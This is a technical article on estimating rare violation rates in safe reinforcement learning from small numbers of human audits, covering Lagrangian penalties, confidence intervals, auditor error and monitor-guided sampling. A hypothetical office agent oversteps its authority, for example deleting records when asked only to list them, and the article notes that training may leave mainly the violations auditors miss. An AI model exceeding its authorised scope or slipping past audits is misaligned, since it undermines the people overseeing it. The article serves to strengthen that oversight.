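# Estimating rare violation rates from few audits in safe reinforcement learning

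## Audits, violation budgets and the penalty that training adjusts

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a rule that the agent must never break, or may break only up to a stated rate. A common way to enforce the rule is to penalise violations, raising the penalty's weight when the agent breaks the rule too often and lowering it when the agent stays under the limit. Adjusting the weight therefore requires measuring how often the agent breaks the rule. This is easy in a simulator, but hard when violations are rare and are found only when a person inspects the agent's work, because the weight then depends on a handful of observed violations, and often on none.

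### Maximising reward under a violation budget

An episode is one complete run of the agent on a task. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes π so that the expected total reward of an episode, J(π), goes up. The constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action) adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit d on it. As Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write it, the problem is to

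maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular, since cost then has the same mathematical form as reward and the two add up easily.

For a rule that an episode either breaks or keeps, the natural cost is a flag V, equal to 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The expected value of such a flag is the probability p that it equals 1:

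J_C(π) = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p.

The limit on expected cost thus becomes a limit on the violation rate, p ≤ d, where d is the violation budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach in robotics to cap the probability that a robot leaves its safe region at any point in an episode.

The flag has to cover the whole episode. If every step carries its own 0/1 flag, the total counts violations. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected count, and it can be much smaller. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent that breaks the rule ten times in one episode has the same expected count, 0.001, as an agent that breaks it once in each of ten episodes, but its violation rate is a tenth as high. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*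 (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the share of steps, for example by requiring video-game characters to keep off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time. Even a violation rate of 0.001 per step would put a violation in almost 10 per cent of 100-step episodes if the steps were independent. The expected count equals the probability when a violation can happen only once per episode, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves.

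A budget of this kind tolerates some violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost guarantees nothing about any single run, and that in practice one can only estimate the expectation from finitely many runs. A designer who can accept no violations needs one of the stricter formulations in the survey, which require the constraint to hold with probability 1, although no amount of sampling can confirm that it does.

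### The multiplier

The designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each violation. If the penalty is too small, the agent ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the agent neglects its task. To measure how hard it is to find the right penalty by hand, Roy and colleagues trained navigation agents with penalties between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward. With two rules, there were 49 combinations of penalties, and two runs produced an agent that kept both rules and still did the task well. With three rules, there were 343 combinations, and no run produced such an agent.

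Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training instead. They fold the constraint into the objective,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(p − d),

and look for the policy that makes L as large as possible against the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that makes it as small as possible. The multiplier works as a price: with λ = 50, an episode that contains a violation loses 50 points of reward. While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus penalties. While the policy stays fixed, L changes with λ at the rate −(p − d), so a step downhill raises λ when p is above the budget and lowers it when p is below. Nobody knows the true p, so an estimate p̂ takes its place:

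λ ← max(0, λ + η(p̂ − d)).

The step size η sets how far the multiplier moves for a given gap between the estimated rate and the budget.

Stooke and colleagues note that engineers call this integral control. Apart from the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the running sum of every past gap. An error in p̂ therefore stays in λ until later errors happen to cancel it. The running sum also responds late. In most of the simulated robot tasks they tried, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated around it, even though the simulator reported every cost. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that, under such methods, the policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting. This matters if anyone inspects or deploys policies from partway through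 training.

With audits, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The current policy runs a batch of N episodes.
2. Auditors inspect n of them and record V = 1 or V = 0 for each.
3. The number of violations found, k, gives the estimate. If the auditors chose at random, p̂ = k/n.
4. The multiplier moves by η(p̂ − d), stopping at zero.
5. The policy update pushes J − λp upwards at the new λ, and the next batch begins.

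Stooke and colleagues use this same procedure, apart from the audit. They also divide the objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ does not cause a destructively large change in the policy.

The policy update needs the audit labels too. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the gradient of a whole-episode constraint. In its simplest form, it multiplies each episode's flag V by the direction in which the policy would make that episode's actions more likely, then averages over episodes. An episode with V = 0 adds nothing to the average. When the auditors find no violation, the estimated gradient is zero, so even a large λ has no effect on the update, and the agent gets no example of what to avoid.

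### Costs that stay hidden unless someone looks

The usual benchmarks do not have this difficulty. Safety Gym, the suite that Stooke and colleagues used, records a cost whenever the robot touches a hazard, in episodes of 1,000 steps. In the related Safety Gymnasium, according to *SB-TRPO* (2025), costs arise from touching or displacing hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding velocity limits. The simulator computes these costs automatically at every step, so the estimate can use every episode, and more episodes are easy to generate.

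Theoretical guarantees can require far more episodes than any team of auditors will audit. For the safety guarantee of Mestres and colleagues to cover an estimation error of 0.001, with a 5 per cent chance of failure at each policy update, their formula requires at least 8.8 million episodes per update. This figure is calculated for a constraint value between −1 and 1. The formula is conservative because it does not use the fact that violations are rare.

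Some recent work starts from human judgement. In Chen and colleagues' method, evaluators give a yes/no verdict on the harmlessness of every run used to estimate the constraint. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) comes closer to an audit. To certify a training set, it uses one yes/no label on each of 200 episodes drawn uniformly from a fixed dataset, and ranks the rest using comparisons of short clips. The benchmark's cost function stood in for the human labeller. The target, however, was an unsafe share of at most 25 per cent. For a budget of 1 in 1,000, the same 200 labels would have to support a limit 250 times lower.

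The nearest formal model of the audited setting is the monitored Markov decision process, which Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* for rewards that the agent cannot always observe. The environment produces a reward at every step. The states and actions of a second process, the monitor, determine whether the agent receives that reward or only the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent's goal is still to maximize the total of the true rewards, including those it does not observe. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves, so that the agent stops receiving rewards even though its task has not changed. An unobserved reward differs from a reward of zero because ⊥ has no numerical value. In a sparse-reward problem,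 the agent observes every reward, although most are uninformative.

The monitored model fits the audited setting quite well if cost replaces reward and an audit replaces the monitor. Every episode has a true value of V; the auditors reveal n of these values, and the remaining N − n come back as ⊥. The settings differ in two ways. The monitored model has no budget, only a total to maximise. It also lets the agent influence what it observes, whereas in the audited setting the auditors alone choose what to reveal. In a corridor world in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), for example, the agent must push a button, which lowers its reward, before it can see what its coins are worth.

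Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three ways for training to handle unobserved rewards (⊥), using a simulated plant-watering robot that could ask for monitoring at a small reward penalty. When they counted unobserved rewards as zero, the robot ended up asking for monitoring all the time. When they discarded the unobserved steps, it asked whenever it watered a plant. The robot watered well and stopped asking only when they used a learned reward model to predict the missing rewards.

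The first mistake has an exact counterpart in auditing. If auditors read one episode in fifty and the training code counts the other forty-nine as clean, p̂ is fifty times too low on average, so an agent at ten times its budget appears to be at a fifth of it. Discarding the unaudited episodes is less of a worry here. It failed on the robot because the robot controlled what was observed, but when audits are chosen at random, it leaves the average of p̂ correct.

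The theory also makes two assumptions that auditors should check. The first, truthfulness, is that the monitor shows either the real value or nothing, which for an audit means that the reader never mislabels a log. The second is that every reward has some chance of being seen. If some rewards can never be seen, no method can guarantee finding the best policy, so Kazemipour and colleagues instead assume the worst about whatever the agent can never observe. A violation that leaves no trace in the log breaks this second assumption, and reading more logs will not reveal it.

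### A software agent with 200 audits per update

Suppose a software agent carries out office tasks on a company's computers. A violation is an action outside the agent's authorised scope, such as deleting old records when the user asked only for a list of them. The same command can be proper in one task and out of scope in another, so only a person who reads the whole log, from the instruction to the last action, can tell whether a violation occurred. The agent runs N = 10,000 episodes between policy updates, and auditors read n = 200 of them, chosen at random for now. The budget is d = 0.001, or 1 violating episode in 1,000. All further figures for this agent are calculated from these numbers, not measured.

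An agent exactly at its budget produces 10 violating episodes per batch on average. The auditors read 2 per cent of the batch, so they can expect to find

200 × 0.001 = 0.2 violations per update,

or about one violation in every five updates. At least four updates in five find nothing.

The estimate is also coarse. Because 200 audits give p̂ in steps of 0.005, it is either zero or at least five times the budget. With η = 1,000, an update with no observed violations lowers λ by 1, and an update with one raises it by 4. Both changes can result from chance alone while the policy's true violation rate stays at the budget of 0.001. Finding no violations is also weak evidence that the policy is within budget, because an agent with a true rate of 0.003, three times the budget, would still show none in about 55 per cent of updates.

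When 200 audits find no violations, the true rate could still be above zero, and the company needs to know how high. Pooling several batches might help, but the policy changes between them. Auditors might catch more violations by reading the logs that look suspicious, but k/n would then no longer estimate p, and someone would have to correct for how the logs were chosen. The labels could perhaps train a model to judge the other 9,800 episodes, though with one violation every five updates it would have very little to learn from. The company must also decide how many audits to accumulate before adjusting the multiplier, and whether training should aim below 0.001 to leave room for error, since an agent under too heavy a penalty gives up useful work and one under too light a penalty keeps overstepping its authority. Before using the finished policy, it must decide how many fresh audits to require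 and how few violations they must contain.

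## Estimating the violation rate from randomly chosen audits

When auditors choose logs at random, the share of audited episodes with violations, p̂ = k/n, equals the true violation rate on average. But with 200 audits and a violation budget of 1 in 1,000, the estimate from any single update is far from the true rate. If some episodes are more likely to be selected than others, each violation found needs a weight, which the next section covers.

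### The error in a raw count

An audited episode's flag V is 0 or 1, so V² = V, and both have expected value p. The variance of one flag is therefore

E[V²] − (E[V])² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

If the n audited episodes are independent, their variances add up, and the number of violations found, k, has expected value np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing k by n gives

E[p̂] = p and Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n.

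The standard error is the square root of this variance. For a rare event it means little until one compares it with p, since an error of 0.001 is trivial for a rate of 0.2 and enormous for a rate of 0.001. Dividing by p gives

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

If n randomly chosen logs are read and the violation rate is p, the expected number of violations found is np. The precision of the estimate depends on this number, so reading more logs helps only by turning up more violations. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that a purely random search for failures in systems such as cars and aircraft can become inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare.

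When the office agent's violation rate exactly equals its budget, the audits find no violation in 82 per cent of updates, one in 16 per cent and two or more in just under 2 per cent. The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.0022, or 2.2 times the budget. The estimate is correct on average only because many zeros offset an occasional estimate that is at least five times too high.

### The policy's rate and this batch's violations

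A batch of 10,000 episodes is itself a sample of what the policy does. The share of violating episodes in one batch can differ from the policy's rate p, and the variance of p̂ splits accordingly:

p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)/N + p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N).

The first term on the right is the variance due to chance variation in the batch, and the second is the variance due to the random choice of episodes to audit. With 200 audits out of 10,000 episodes, the first term is only 2 per cent of the total variance.

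The first term matters more as the number of audits increases. If the auditors read all 10,000 logs, the second term vanishes and they know exactly how many violations the batch contained, but they still do not know the policy's violation rate p. An agent at its budget produces 10 violating episodes per batch on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so even a complete audit leaves a relative standard error of about 32 per cent in the estimate of p. Around 3 per cent of batches would contain four violations or fewer, and around 5 per cent would contain sixteen or more, without any change in the agent.

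To assess the damage already done, the company needs the number of violating episodes in the batch. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) covers intervals for samples from a finite population such as this one. The uncorrected formulas apply to the budget and the multiplier, because these concern the policy and the next batch will be a fresh draw from it. If 200 audited logs show no violations, the batch could still contain up to 147 violating episodes at 95 per cent confidence, while the budget allows 10.

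### Intervals from zero, one or two violations

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range computed from the audits by a rule that, over many repetitions, captures the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. The textbook rule, which statisticians call the normal or Wald interval, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When k = 0, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval contains only 0. If the company relied on this interval, it would conclude from 200 clean logs that violations are impossible. With a budget of 200 audits, this happens in 82 per cent of updates, so the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true rate only 18 per cent of the time. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate a coverage of 45.2 per cent for about 600 observations at the same rate, which is roughly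 the chance of finding at least one violation. According to *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008), coverage can fall well below the stated level even when the sample is very large.

Using the normal interval only when there are enough hits, say 30, is circular, as Bai and Lam (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*. The approximation is good when np is large, but the only evidence that np is large is the observed count, and trusting the count requires an approximation of the same kind.

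The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by asking which rates p are compatible with the observed p̂, using the standard error that each candidate p would imply. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With no hits, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), which is 0.0188 for 200 audits.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution without approximation. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer hits would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more hits would have that probability. When k = 0, the lower end is zero.

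When n audits contain no violations (k = 0), the rule of three gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate. A policy with violation rate p yields n clean audits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. For 200 audits, the approximate bound is 0.015 and the exact value is 0.0149. This bound is one-sided, with the full 5 per cent risk on the upper side. The two-sided exact interval puts 2.5 per cent on each side, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/n.

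A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for p. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the distribution after k violations in n audits is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), as if the auditors had seen a violations and b clean episodes before they started. The table uses two priors. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.001, so it assumes that the agent's violation rate is probably near its budget.

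95 per cent intervals from 200 audits, in violations per 1,000 episodes (the budget is 1):

| Method | 0 found | 1 found | 2 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −4.8 to 14.8 | −3.8 to 23.8 |
| Wilson | 0 to 18.8 | 0.9 to 27.8 | 2.7 to 35.7 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 18.3 | 0.1 to 27.5 | 1.2 to 35.7 |
| Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.1 to 18.2 | 1.2 to 27.4 | 3.1 to 35.5 |
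| Beta(1, 999) prior | 0.02 to 3.1 | 0.2 to 4.6 | 0.5 to 6.0 |

All the methods except the normal interval and the Beta(1, 999) prior give nearly the same upper end. With any of those similar methods, the company cannot exclude a violation rate about 18 times its budget after 200 clean audits.

The lower ends differ more. Wilson's interval is not guaranteed to reach its stated coverage level. For an agent with a true rate of 0.0008, it contains that rate only 85 per cent of the time, because a single hit raises its lower end to 0.0009. In these misses the whole interval lies above the true rate, so its upper end is still a valid upper bound. Bai and Lam prove that the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval always reaches its stated level, though it is wider than necessary. They recommend it where that level must hold, as it must for a violation budget, so it is the sensible default here. They also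 derive an interval from Chernoff's inequality that has a simple formula and the same guarantee, but with no hits its upper end is twice as high as the exact interval's.

Nearly all of the information in the Beta(1, 999) row, which looks far more informative than the others, comes from the prior. The prior counts as 1,000 imaginary episodes, against 200 real ones. Under this prior, the probability that the agent exceeds its budget is 37 per cent before any audit and 30 per cent after 200 clean audits. After the same audits, the probability is 82 per cent under the uniform prior and 53 per cent under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), a common compromise. A company could defend a strong prior by pointing to audits of earlier policies, but training has changed the policy since then. Anyone who reports a Bayesian figure from so few hits should also report the prior, and preferably the result under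 a second prior.

With 200 audits, the exact interval can also show that an agent exceeds its budget, but not that it is within it. Two hits put the lower end at 1.2 per 1,000, just above the budget, while even zero hits leave the upper end above it. A finding that the agent is over budget is valid only for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. An agent exactly at its budget has a 1.7 per cent chance of producing two or more hits in one update, but a 59 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 updates. A company that checks after every update therefore needs the bounds for repeated looks described in the section on acceptance tests.

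### How many audits a budget requires

Solving the relative standard error for n gives the number of audits needed for a relative error r:

n = (1 − p)/(r²p).

A relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 detected violations, whatever the violation rate p, and hence about 100/p audits. A 95 per cent margin of ±10 per cent is stricter. It extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it requires almost four times as many audits. McGrath and Burke calculate that this margin requires about 380,000 observations at a rate of 0.001. They consider margins between 10 and 50 per cent of the rate reasonable for most purposes, but even a 50 per cent margin requires about 15,000 observations at that rate. At a margin of 40 per cent, the exact interval requires about 40 per cent more observations than the normal one.

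Often the company needs only to decide whether the agent's violation rate is at its budget d or at twice that. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm about an agent at d and a 20 per cent chance of missing an agent at 2d. The usual normal approximation then gives about 8/d audits. An exact binomial calculation gives slightly more, because violations come in whole numbers, and the resulting rule is to raise the alarm at 15 or more violations.

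| Budget d | Audits for 10% relative standard error | Audits to tell d from 2d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,900 | about 905 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | about 9,060 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | about 90,600 |

Each tenfold cut in the budget multiplies the number of audits needed by ten. The first target needs more audits than nine fully audited batches would supply. The second, telling 0.001 from 0.002, needs about 9,000 audits, or nine-tenths of a batch. At 200 audits per update, the office agent would need 500 updates for the first target and 45 for the second, and its policy would have to stay the same throughout.

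Because the precision depends on the number of violations found, auditors could instead keep reading until they have found a set number. This fixes the relative precision in advance but makes the number of audits random, so the intervals need their own formulas, which Bai and Lam also work out. Finding 30 violations takes 30,000 audits on average at a rate of 0.001, and more if the agent is safer.

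The same difficulty arises in ordinary software monitoring, even though errors there are much less rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call random sampling inefficient for deployed classifiers with very few errors. One proprietary system they tested was wrong on 0.44 per cent of 342,035 cases. By the formula above, estimating that rate to within a 10 per cent relative standard error would take about 22,600 labels, more than four times the office agent's budget.

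### When auditors make mistakes

More audits shrink every error discussed so far. They do nothing about an auditor who misreads logs at a steady rate.

An auditor's sensitivity, s, is the probability of flagging an episode that contains a violation. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of flagging one that does not, and specificity is 1 − f. The share of audits that end in a flag settles at

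observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose the office agent is at its budget, and the auditors catch 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 1 clean log in 200. Then

observed rate = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0059.

From the audits, the agent appears to be at almost six times its budget. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of flags that are correct, which is s·p divided by the observed rate. Here the share is 15 per cent, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than five to one. A million audits would give the company a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. Even an agent that never broke the rule would show a rate of 0.005.

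This upward bias is typical of rare events. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers, and find that raw rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For audits, false alarms and missed violations cancel when the true violation rate is p = f/(f + 1 − s), which is 0.048 for these auditors. Below that, the raw rate overstates the true rate on average.

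If s and f are known, solving the equation for p removes the bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. In the notation that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses for failure rates, it is

p̂_corrected = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

Applied to the example, it gives (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, as it should. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out its variance. Writing R for the observed rate, and supposing that the company measured s on m₁ logs with known violations and f on m₀ logs known to be clean, the variance is approximately

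[R(1 − R)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error. At 200 audits, the standard error is 6.0 times the budget, compared with 2.2 times for perfect auditors, because false alarms add noise. Reaching a 10 per cent relative standard error would take about 730,000 audits, instead of the 100,000 needed with perfect auditors.

The other two terms do not depend on n. If the company estimated sensitivity from 50 known violations, the resulting error would be only 5 per cent of the budget. Estimating the false-alarm rate from 1,000 clean logs would leave an error of 2.5 times the budget, however many episodes the auditors then read. Lee and colleagues propose running a small pilot, then dividing the remaining calibration labels according to where they reduce the error most. For rare violations, nearly all of these labels should go to clean logs.

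Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the effect at a much higher rate. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction, the estimate was 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Their figures imply that about four-fifths of the variance came from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people.

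The correction can also return a negative rate. With f = 0.005, the auditors expect one false alarm per 200 clean logs, so an update with no flags gives an estimate of −0.0056. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable for a figure reported once, but in a training loop the negative values have to stay in the running sum. If the company set them to zero, the average estimate for an agent at its budget would be 2.7 times the budget, and the multiplier would keep rising even though the agent was meeting its budget. For intervals, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the normal approximation suggested by Rogan and Gladen performs poorly. Lee and colleagues adapt a version that first adds a few artificial successes and failures to each count.

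An easier remedy is to have a second person reread every flagged log, so that fewer false alarms enter the count. This is little extra work, because the auditors flag about 1.2 logs per update. If the second reader were equally good and made mistakes independently, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.000025 and the sensitivity to 0.81. True finds would then outnumber false ones by about 32 to 1, and the raw rate would be only 17 per cent too low. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an ambiguous rule can mislead both readers, but second checks can still remove many flags. In one review of an ordering agent's conversations (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026, *Catching One in Five*), reviewers suspected 147 problems, and a sceptical second check confirmed 85.

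Rereading flagged logs does not recover the violations that the first reader missed. In an extreme case from the same study, a company used an automated gate to catch faulty conversations by its agent, which takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of a batch of 100, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. A gate that flags nothing has s = f = 0, so the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. The AI judge attached to the system had detected many of the problems. It recorded a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but these notes did not count because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. This is a small study by one company of its own product, and the 22 per cent detection rate it reports for another batch is based on 2 of 9 recurring problems. But if an office agent's auditors had that sensitivity and no false alarms, the agent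 would appear to be exactly on budget when its true violation rate was 4.5 times the budget.

All of this assumes that s and f stay the same as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid when the proportion of bad cases changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a case is truly bad. That would suit training, where p is supposed to fall. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this condition by having one AI judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When s − f differs between models, applying the same error rates to both can reverse which appears better, and the resulting bias grows as 1/(s − f).

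The proviso looks especially doubtful under a violation penalty. Training suppresses the violations that auditors catch, so those that remain are likely to be ones auditors tend to miss, and s may fall as training continues. To detect this drop, auditors need calibration logs from the current policy, including some with violations that were planted or confirmed by a more thorough inspection.

### Episodes that fail together

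The variance formula also assumed independent episodes. If the office agent receives the same kind of request many times, and the wording of that request invites it to overstep, violations come in clumps. Suppose the audited episodes fall into groups of m that share a task, and let ρ be the correlation between two flags in the same group. For rare violations, ρ is close to the chance that a second episode in the group contains a violation, given that the first one does. Each flag now has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others in its group. Adding these to the variance of k gives

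Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent audits that would be equally informative. If the 200 audits cover 20 tasks with 10 episodes each, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 audits are only as informative as 54 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 4.3 times the budget, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 0.015 to 0.056.

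Auditing more episodes of the same tasks reduces the standard error only slightly. Suppose the entire batch consisted of those 20 tasks, drawn from the much wider range of work the agent will do, with 500 episodes each. Reading all 10,000 logs would still leave a standard error of 3.9 times the budget, compared with 0.32 times for independent episodes. In a batch of 1,000 tasks with 10 episodes each, 200 random audits rarely pick the same task twice, so the design effect is only about 1.05. The company therefore gains more from varying the tasks than from repeating them, and auditors should record which task each log came from.

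When groups differ in size or ρ is unknown, resampling whole groups can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this for comparisons between reviews of scientific papers. It resamples the 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all comparisons from one paper together, and redraws the classifier's error rates each time so that the interval reflects both clustering and misclassification. If the auditors found no violations, every resample also contains none, and the interval for the raw rate collapses to zero, as the normal interval did. In that case, the exact bound, with n divided by a cautious guess at the design effect, is safer.

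## Choosing which episodes to audit

Random audits waste much of the auditors' time. In the office agent's batch, thousands of logs record routine work, such as looking up a date, in which the agent had little opportunity to exceed its authority. Auditors can find the riskier logs by using a monitor score, which is a quick automatic rating of how likely an episode is to contain a violation. The monitor could be a list of risky commands or a language model that skims every log.

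If auditors favour the episodes that the monitor flags, the share of audits that find a violation no longer estimates the agent's violation rate. Suppose a batch of 10,000 episodes contains 10 violations, exactly the number budgeted, and the monitor flags 100 episodes, including 8 of the 10. Auditors who read all the flagged logs and 100 of the others find at least 8 violations in 200 audits. The raw rate is therefore at least 4 per cent, or 40 times the budget. More audits chosen the same way would not help. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that plain averages of selectively audited cases can stay biased even with infinitely many audits. To remove the bias, the company has to know how likely each log was to be read, and give more weight to violations found in logs that were less likely to be read.

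### Weighting violations by their audit probability

Suppose the company gives each episode i its own audit probability q_i, and a random number generator decides, episode by episode, whether the auditors read that log. Let A_i = 1 if they read it and 0 if they do not. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians of those names published in 1952, counts each violation found with the importance weight 1/q_i:

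T̂ = Σ A_i V_i / q_i and p̂ = T̂/N.

Here T̂ estimates T, the number of violating episodes in the batch. A violation found in a log that had a 1 in 50 chance of being read counts as 50 violations.

The flag V_i is fixed once the episode has run, and A_i has expected value q_i, so

E[A_i V_i / q_i] = q_i V_i / q_i = V_i.

Summing over the batch gives E[T̂] = T, so T̂ is correct on average even if the audit probabilities come from a useless monitor.

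The argument requires q_i > 0 for every episode that might contain a violation. If the auditors read only flagged logs, T̂ equals 8 in the example no matter how often they repeat the audit, because they never count the 2 unflagged violations. The argument also requires random selection. If an auditor opens an extra log because it looks interesting, its q_i is unknown, and a violation found there should not be included in T̂.

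The ratio A_i/q_i has variance q_i(1 − q_i)/q_i² = 1/q_i − 1. With independent selections, the variances add up:

Var(T̂) = Σ V_i (1/q_i − 1).

Clean episodes contribute nothing because their V_i is zero, so all of the error comes from violating episodes, mostly from those the auditors were unlikely to read. Dividing by N² gives the variance of p̂ around this batch's rate. When p̂ is used to estimate the policy's rate, its error also includes chance variation between batches.

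### Ten violations and an imperfect monitor

Without a monitor, every q_i is 0.02. With 10 true violations, the estimated count then has a variance of 10 × 49 = 490, or a standard error of about 22 violations.

With the monitor, the auditors read every flagged log, so the 8 violations it catches have q = 1 and add no variance. The 2 missed violations are among the 9,900 unflagged logs, of which the auditors read 100. Each unflagged log has an audit probability of 1/99 and a weight of 99, so the variance is 2 × 98 = 196 and the standard error is 14. (Drawing exactly 100 logs instead of selecting each one independently makes almost no difference.) The monitor catches 80 per cent of the violations but reduces the standard error by only 37 per cent.

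The individual estimates also fall almost entirely on two values. In 98 per cent of draws, the auditors find neither of the missed violations and T̂ is 8. In nearly all the remaining draws, they find one of them and T̂ is 8 + 99 = 107. With a step size of 1,000, the multiplier falls by 0.2 when T̂ is 8 and rises by 9.7 when it is 107.

The auditors cannot detect this from their own data, because the standard variance estimate, Σ A_i V_i (1 − q_i)/q_i², uses only the violations they found. It is zero when all of those had q_i = 1, so in 98 per cent of draws the company would report 8 violations with a standard error of zero. It should instead compute an exact upper bound on the number of violations in the unflagged logs. If it audits 100 of the 9,900 unflagged logs and finds no violations, the rest could still contain up to 290 violating episodes at 95 per cent confidence. With 200 clean random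 audits, the bound for the whole batch would be 147, about half as large, because all the audits would go to random logs instead of only half going to unflagged ones. Using the monitor makes the estimate more precise on average but weakens the guarantee for anyone who does not trust the monitor.

A false alarm in an unflagged log adds 99 imaginary violations to the count, so the second reader should start with those finds.

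### The square-root rule

Reading every flagged log is the obvious way to use a monitor, but it is usually not the most precise. Let r_i be the predicted probability that episode i contains a violation. Averaged over what the auditors do not yet know, the variance is

Σ r_i (1/q_i − 1).

The company wants to minimise this sum while keeping the expected number of audits, Σ q_i, equal to n. Adding a little audit probability to episode i reduces the sum at the rate r_i/q_i². If this rate were higher for one episode than for another, moving audit probability to it would help, so at the best allocation the rate is the same for all of them. Hence

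q_i = n √r_i / Σ √r_j,

with any value above 1 cut to 1 and the spare audits shared among the rest. An episode that is 100 times as likely to contain a violation should be audited 10 times as often. Auditing it 100 times as often would leave the low-scoring episodes with such small audit probabilities that the weights on their violations would dominate the error.

In the example, flagged episodes have r = 0.08 and the others r = 2/9,900. The square-root rule assigns about 33 audits to the flagged episodes and 167 to the rest, which reduces the standard error to 11.5. The table repeats the calculation for monitors with different recall, the share of violations that the monitor flags. In every row, the monitor flags 100 episodes and the batch contains 10 violations.

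| Recall | Standard error, all 100 flagged and 100 others | Square-root split (flagged / others) | Standard error, square-root split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.1 | 18 / 182 | 17.0 |
| 80% | 14.0 | 33 / 167 | 11.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 46 / 154 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 3.1 |

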